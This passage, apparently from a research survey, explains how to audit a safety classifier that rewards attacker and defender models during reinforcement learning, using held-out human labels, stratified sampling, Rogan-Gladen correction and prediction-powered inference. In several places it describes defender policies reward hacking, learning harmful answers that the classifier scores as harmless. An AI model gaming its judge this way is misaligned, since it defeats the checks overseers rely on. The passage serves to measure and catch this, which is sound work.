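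The accuracy curve is still useful because it suggests that training on new text didn't make the evaluator worse on old text, as often happens with other models. But Tan and colleagues also claim that the evaluator strongly resists reward hacking, which a test on ordinary answers can't establish. Establishing it would require comparing a run that retrains the evaluator with one that keeps it frozen, using reliable labels for what the policies wrote late in each run.

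Retraining the classifier also makes progress harder to measure. If the classifier is frozen, a fall in the attack success rate means the text has changed, but if it is retrained, the same fall may only mean that the classifier has become more lenient. A developer can partly avoid this problem by scoring the same stored answers with every version of the classifier, including answers from early and late in training.

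### Whether people read the policy text

Liu and colleagues report no human labels for the text their attacker and defender wrote. Paulus and colleagues based their safety comparisons on GPT-4o and other automated judges, and Tan and colleagues used a vote of models to label the evaluator's training text. All three teams changed the judge in informative ways, but each checked one automated judge against another.

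In a human audit of a training run, people would label answers from several checkpoints and calculate the classifier's recall r and false-positive rate f at each. This would show directly whether r − f shrinks during training, which neither reward curves nor benchmark scores can show. It would also help explain any fall in precision. If harmful answers became rarer while r and f stayed the same, the fall would be due to prevalence alone. If f also rose, selection or new regions would be the more likely cause.

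Liu and colleagues already had much of the material needed to measure WildGuard's error rates on the text it was used to reward. To find out how often their attackers refused, they sampled between 3,000 and 5,000 attacks per model from three checkpoints between steps 100 and 200, and used a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to identify the refusals. If people had read even a few hundred of those attacks, along with the defender's answers and WildGuard's verdicts, the paper could have reported those error rates. The audit would also have needed answers from the original model and from a few early steps, because those checkpoints miss the first half of training, when the defender was changing fastest.

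## Checking the classifier with held-out human labels

Held-out human labels are people's verdicts on a sample of outputs, kept out of all training and used only to measure the judge. With a few hundred of them per checkpoint, a team can estimate a classifier's errors on the text it is rewarding at that moment, whatever its record on benchmarks. The method is ordinary survey sampling:

1. Before training starts, write down what counts as a harmful answer and choose the checkpoints to audit, including the starting model.
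2. At each checkpoint, freeze the attacker and the defender. Save a large random batch of their exchanges with the classifier's verdicts and scores.
3. Split the batch into flagged and unflagged answers, and draw a random sample from each part.
4. Shuffle the samples together, hide the verdicts, and have at least two people label every answer.
5. Weight the results by the size of each part to estimate the true rate of harm and the classifier's precision, recall and false-positive rate.
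6. Repeat at later checkpoints with new samples and the same labelling rule.

The training log is the easiest source for the batch, because it holds the answers whose rewards came from the classifier. But reinforcement learning usually samples several answers to the same prompt, and a classifier tends to be right or wrong about all of them. Suppose 200 labels cover 20 prompts with ten answers each, and errors on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. Those labels provide only about as much information as 54 independent ones. Keeping one random answer per prompt before splitting the batch avoids the problem.

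### A worked example

Suppose the batch contains 10,000 answers and the classifier flags 30% of them. People label 200 answers from each part.

| | Answers in batch | Labelled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,000 | 200 | 90 (45%) | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 7,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 140 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 94 | 1,490 |

Write q for the share of answers flagged, p for precision, and m for the share of unflagged answers that are harmful. The true rate of harm is then

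ρ = q·p + (1 − q)·m = 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 14.9%

Its standard error, with n₁ flagged and n₀ unflagged answers labelled, is

√( q²·p(1 − p)/n₁ + (1 − q)²·m(1 − m)/n₀ )

The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 12.4% to 17.4%. The classifier's own estimate was 30%, about twice the true rate.

Precision is 45%. Recall (r) is 1,350 of 1,490, or about 91%, and the false-positive rate (f) is 1,650 of 8,510, or about 19%. The difference r − f, which determines the direction of learning when errors are random, is about 0.71.

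Flagged answers make up half of the sample but only 30% of the batch, so pooling the 400 labels without weighting them would give inflated estimates of 23.5% for the rate of harm and 96% for recall.

Recall is the least certain of these figures because it depends on four missed answers. The 95% interval for m runs from about 0.5% to 5%, which implies 38 to 353 missed answers in the batch and a recall between 79% and 97%.

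*Lumen-bench* (2026), a test of chat models that can operate software tools, checked its judge against human labels. One author labelled 83 Portuguese cases from four categories of verdict, and the team weighted the results by how common each category was among 16,822 responses. The judge's estimate of the harmful share was 94.8%, while the weighted human estimate was 82.5%, with an interval from 69.4% to 92.9%. Without weights, the human estimate would have been 48%. The interval is wide because the sample is so small that one disagreement can represent hundreds of responses. The interval does not account for mistakes by the single annotator.

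### Where to spend the labels

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested ways of choosing which answers people should label. They took fully human-labelled datasets, hid the labels, and revealed only those for the answers each method selected. They recommend starting with a simple design: group the answers by the judge's score, sample each group in proportion to its size, and take the weighted average of the human labels.

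In the worked example, a proportional sample would have 120 flagged answers and 280 unflagged ones, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The equal split has a slightly smaller margin, 2.5 points, because flagged answers are a mix of harmful and harmless, while nearly all unflagged ones are harmless. A random sample of 400 would have a margin of 3.5 points.

A team that trusted its classifier might go further and label 360 flagged answers and only 40 unflagged ones. The margin would then widen to 3.4 points, and the team would have a 45% chance of finding no missed harm. Liu, Zou and colleagues report that unequal sampling reduced the error in some of their datasets, but could increase it where human labels varied a lot even though the judge's scores were confident. Training against a classifier probably makes this worse, since it favours answers that the classifier confidently misjudges.

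Some designs use a small pilot sample to decide how to allocate the remaining labels. On 19 question-answering systems, a cautious version of this approach lowered the estimation error for 17, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Pilot labels can bias an estimate if they influence the rest of the sample and also count towards the result. An audit of several checkpoints can easily avoid this by using the labels from one checkpoint to plan the sample for the next.

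### How many labels a change requires

To detect a fall in precision from p₁ to p₂ between two checkpoints, a team needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

labelled flagged answers at each. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Starting from 0.835, the precision that Gao measured for the HarmBench classifier:

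| Precision falls to | Labelled flagged answers needed per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.635 | about 70 |
| 0.735 | about 260 |
| 0.785 | about 960 |

With the 200 flagged answers in the worked example, the team would have about a 69% chance of detecting the ten-point fall. Comparing the starting model with four later checkpoints raises the risk of at least one false alarm to nearly 20%, so the team should choose its main comparison in advance. The audit also has to compare recall and the false-positive rate, since a drop in prevalence alone can lower precision.

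Recall gets harder to measure as the defender improves. Suppose only 2% of answers are harmful late in training, the classifier still catches 90% of them, and its false-positive rate is still 19%. A batch of 10,000 then contains 20 missed answers among almost 8,000 unflagged ones. If the team labels 200 of the unflagged answers, it has a 60% chance of finding no misses. That result would be consistent with up to 1.5% of unflagged answers being harmful, which would put recall as low as 60%. People would have to read about 1,600 unflagged answers to find even four misses.

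The team can reduce the number of answers people have to read by sampling more heavily from unflagged answers that scored close to the threshold or that a different judge flagged. It still needs a random sample of the other unflagged answers, because a defender rewarded with graded scores learns to write answers with very low harm scores. The harmful answers it has learned to get past the classifier may therefore be the ones with the lowest scores.

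### What the annotators decide

To measure the classifier's errors, annotators should apply the rule it was trained on. For the HarmBench classifier, the rule is whether the response complies with the harmful request, even if the instructions it gives are wrong. Testing whether the reward tracks real danger is a separate task, and it requires annotators to judge whether the response would help someone cause harm.

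A team can get both by asking about compliance for every answer and about usefulness only for the answers that comply. In the worked example, specialists would need to read 94 answers instead of 400.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that studies of attacks seldom define success precisely, and that without a definition a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning. Annotators should read the whole answer, even if the classifier receives only the beginning.

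Small labelling errors matter most among unflagged answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used outside labellers who had to pass a ten-question quiz, and a review of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether answers were harmful. That is respectable for flagged answers, the only kind they labelled. But if annotators in the worked example wrongly marked 5% of harmless unflagged answers as harmful, they would add more than 340 false misses to the 140 real ones, and the estimated recall would drop from 91% to about 74%. Having two people label each answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements, would remove many of these errors.

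Teams usually report agreement between annotators as a kappa, which corrects for chance, but kappa is misleading when nearly all the answers have the same label. Suppose two people each mark four of 200 unflagged answers as harmful, with only one in common. They agree on 97% of the answers, yet kappa is about 0.23. Gao left kappa out of his audit because nearly all the answers in it were harmful. Raw agreement in each part of the sample, with the number of disputed answers, is easier to interpret.

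Annotators' standards can also drift. If they label the first checkpoint in March and the last in May, a change in their strictness will look like a change in the classifier. The safest approach is to store the answers from every checkpoint and label them in one shuffled set. A team that needs results during training can include some earlier answers in each new set and check that they get the same labels.

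### Keeping the labels out of training

A label is no longer held out once it has influenced the classifier's threshold, its instructions, the reward weights or the choice of final checkpoint. HarmBench's 600 validation examples are a mild case of this problem, because they also shaped the labels used for training. Using human labels to fix the classifier is a good idea, but they should be a separate set from the labels used to check it. The two sets should not share seed requests, or near-identical answers to the same request could end up in both.

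If the classifier changes, a team can reuse its stored labels by running the new classifier on the same answers, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. But once the new classifier supplies the reward, the policies start adapting to it, so the team needs labels on the text the policies write from then on.

### Why benchmark error rates can't be carried over

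It would be much cheaper to take the classifier's error rates from a benchmark and use them to correct the flagged share. Epidemiologists have a formula for this, the Rogan–Gladen correction of 1978, which estimates how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Let s be specificity, the share of harmless answers that the classifier correctly leaves unflagged, so that s = 1 − f. The share of answers flagged is

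q = ρr + (1 − ρ)(1 − s)

and solving for ρ gives

ρ = (q + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction for automated judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in r and s as well as q.

The formula is exact if r and s are correct, but a small error in s can make the result badly wrong when harm is rare. Suppose the classifier flags 16.64% of answers and its recall is 97%.

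| Assumed specificity | Estimated rate of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2.0% |
| 0.84 | 0.8% |
| 0.80 | −4.4% |

Gao's results on the HarmBench validation set imply a specificity of about 0.84. That set has roughly 330 harmless answers, so sampling error alone makes the figure uncertain by about four percentage points either way. The estimated rate of harm could therefore range from below zero to more than 5%, even if the policy's text were exactly like the benchmark's.

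A defender's answers won't be exactly like the benchmark's, and this difference can cause large errors in the estimated harm rate. Earlier tests measured the HarmBench classifier's error rates on several labelled sets. If the classifier flags 16.64% of answers, correcting for its error rates on the HarmBench validation set gives a harm rate of 0.8%. Using its error rates on JailbreakBench gives −17%, and using those on the GCG attacks against two Llama models gives 29%. All three pairs of error rates come from human labels on real answers. Finding out which pair, if any, applies to a defender halfway through training requires labelling some of that defender's answers.

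The instability comes from the denominator, r − f, which statisticians call Youden's J. If r is right but the assumed specificity is too high by e, the estimate is too high by (1 − ρ)e/J. When 2% of answers are harmful, an error of one percentage point in specificity moves the estimate by 1.2 points at J = 0.82 and by almost 10 points at J = 0.1. So if training makes the classifier worse at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, J falls, and the correction becomes less reliable as the classifier's errors increase.

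In Fiedler's example from ordinary question answering, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy on a set of biology questions was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. The judge's J was about 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, so the shared rates were wrong for at least one of them. Estimating the rates separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

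On mathematics questions the two models were nearly tied, and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A defender before and after training is also two different models, so an apparent safety gain that relies on one set of error rates could be wrong for the same reason.

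Lee and colleagues argue that error rates can be reused because r and s can stay constant while the rate of harm changes. This assumption is reasonable when the same judge grades similar text at different times. In attacker-defender training, it accounts for changes in prevalence but ignores selection and new regions.

They also show that using a fixed number of human labels to estimate r and s for the correction can give a less precise result than ignoring the judge and reporting the share of labeled answers that people found harmful. Their formula assumes that the judge has equal recall and specificity and that the supply of judged answers is unlimited. Under those assumptions, the correction is more precise only if both rates are above about 85% when half the answers are harmful, and above about 98% when 2% are. None of the seven chat-model judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection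 of human preferences between chatbot answers, met this standard, although one judge did on another benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines many automated verdicts with a few human labels and makes no assumption about how accurate the verdicts are. For a rate of harm, the estimate is

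(share flagged among the unlabelled answers) − (average of verdict minus human label among the labelled answers)

where a verdict or label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, measures how far the verdicts overstate harm.

Suppose people label 400 random answers from the batch of 10,000. The classifier flagged 120 of them, but 66 of those are harmless. Of the 280 it didn't flag, 6 are harmful. The rectifier is (66 − 6)/400, or 15 percentage points, so the estimated share of harmful answers is 30% − 15% = 15%.

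The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 · √( σ²_d/n + σ²_v/N )

where σ²_d is the variance of the difference between verdict and label, σ²_v is the variance of the verdicts, and n and N are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled answers. Here the margin is 4.0 points. The 400 human labels alone would give 3.5, so this classifier makes so many false alarms that using its verdicts at full weight loses precision.

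Later versions multiply the verdicts by a weight λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even with a biased judge, and that a suitable λ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. In this example, the best λ is about 0.43, which reduces the margin to 2.9 points, the same as for a proportional sample split by verdict.

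The match is expected because splitting the batch by a yes/no verdict gives every answer in a part the same verdict, which leaves the rectifier nothing to correct. Scores contain a little more information than verdicts. When Liu, Zou and colleagues grouped answers into ten bands by score, the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests. Splitting the sample is enough for most audits of a safety classifier.

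Correction may be more useful if the classifier's accuracy varies between subjects. Fisch and Maynez (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, combine correction with stratified sampling and expect the largest gains where a judge's accuracy differs between groups. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software for planning such studies.

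The method remains valid when a policy has learned to exploit the classifier, because it doesn't depend on the classifier being accurate. However, the labels must come from the same policy text as the verdicts, and the classifier must not have learned from them. A rectifier from an earlier checkpoint can be badly wrong. The illustrative classifier from the theory above overstates harm by 7.8 points when 40% of answers are harmful. If the true rate later falls to 2%, the classifier flags 16.6% of answers, and subtracting the old 7.8 points gives an estimate of 8.8%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would get this case right, since r and s haven't changed. If they have changed, both methods fail without new labels.

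### Reporting the results

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce attack success rates that aren't comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two systems, both of which give harmful answers half the time. On the first system, the judge has 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, so the reported success rate averages 60%. On the second, it has 76% recall and a 16% false-positive rate, so the reported rate averages 46%. The researchers recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each target system and attack. For a training run, that means reporting them for each checkpoint.

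Fiedler adds that researchers should report whether their figures are raw or corrected, where the error rates came from, how many labels those rates are based on, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. He treats a low J as a warning sign but doesn't set a minimum acceptable value. When J is low, he advises making a weaker claim rather than switching to whichever estimator gives the most favourable result.

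### Simpler corrections

Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* both suggest multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision. In the worked example this gives 30% × 45% = 13.5%, close to the true rate of 14.9%. The difference is the harmful answers the classifier missed. In general the product equals the true rate multiplied by recall, so with a recall of 56% it would be little more than half the true rate. Gao says that the correction doesn't fix low recall.

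The precision also has to be measured on the policy's own text. Multiplying by the benchmark precision of 0.835 instead would give 25%, which is much further from the true value.

Multiplication is wrong for another reason when the success rate counts behaviours with at least one flagged answer. If a behaviour has five flagged answers, each with a 45% chance of being truly harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful may be far above 45%. For N flagged answers with precision p, it is

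1 − (1 − p)^N

if the judge's errors are independent. This is the reasoning behind collecting several flagged answers before declaring success. At p = 0.45, five of them would give 95% confidence.

However, errors on answers to the same behaviour are rarely independent. Suppose precision is 80% for half of the behaviours and 10% for the other half, which still averages 45%. Five flagged answers to the same behaviour then include at least one truly harmful answer only 70% of the time. If the flagged answers to each behaviour are either all right or all wrong, the figure stays at 45% however many the team collects. Such clustering is a realistic worry. Judges in the human audits were consistently wrong on some behaviours, and a trained policy repeats whatever earns reward, so twenty flagged answers may share one trick and provide hardly more evidence than a single answer.

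Chouldechova and colleagues found that variation between prompts matters even when the judge is assumed perfect. They drew 49 answers per prompt from Llama 2 chat models at various settings. The average success rate per answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature, as more prompts gained a small chance of succeeding. They also criticise a comparison in which one attack had 392 attempts per prompt and the other had one. A prompt that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

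Requiring several flagged answers also discards attacks that work only rarely, and it doesn't recover harmful answers the classifier misses. It is an easy way to screen attacks when the classifier's errors are plausibly independent, but it can't replace human labels on the answers.

### Cost, exposure and disagreement

If two people each spend three minutes on every answer, 400 answers take 40 hours in total, and auditing five checkpoints this way takes 200 hours. A team that doesn't have that much time should audit the starting model and the final checkpoint before adding any in between. Specialist judgments of usefulness cost more per answer, which is a reason to reserve them for answers that comply.

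Annotators also have to read the harmful answers the attacker was trained to obtain, and the sampling plan affects how many they see. The equal split in the worked example gives them 94, while a proportional sample would give them about 60 but make the interval slightly wider. Gao's volunteers knew in advance what they would read and could stop at any time. Those protections are a reasonable minimum for an audit of 80 answers, but people who read such text for weeks would also need limits on daily hours and a way to skip subjects they find distressing.

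A team may decide that outside annotators should never see answers that could contain working instructions for serious harm. The audit then provides no error rate for the subjects where those answers occur. The automated judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* did worst on biology, so an average over the remaining subjects could hide the worst results. A few cleared specialists could label a small, separate sample of the withheld answers.

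Annotators will still disagree on some answers after careful training and a third reading. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disputes, so their intervals leave out this uncertainty. A team can report it by calculating each figure under two rules. If both annotators call 80 of 200 flagged answers harmful and split on another 20, precision is 40% when a harmful label needs both votes and 50% when it needs only one. An apparent change between checkpoints that is smaller than this gap could disappear under a different rule for settling disputes.
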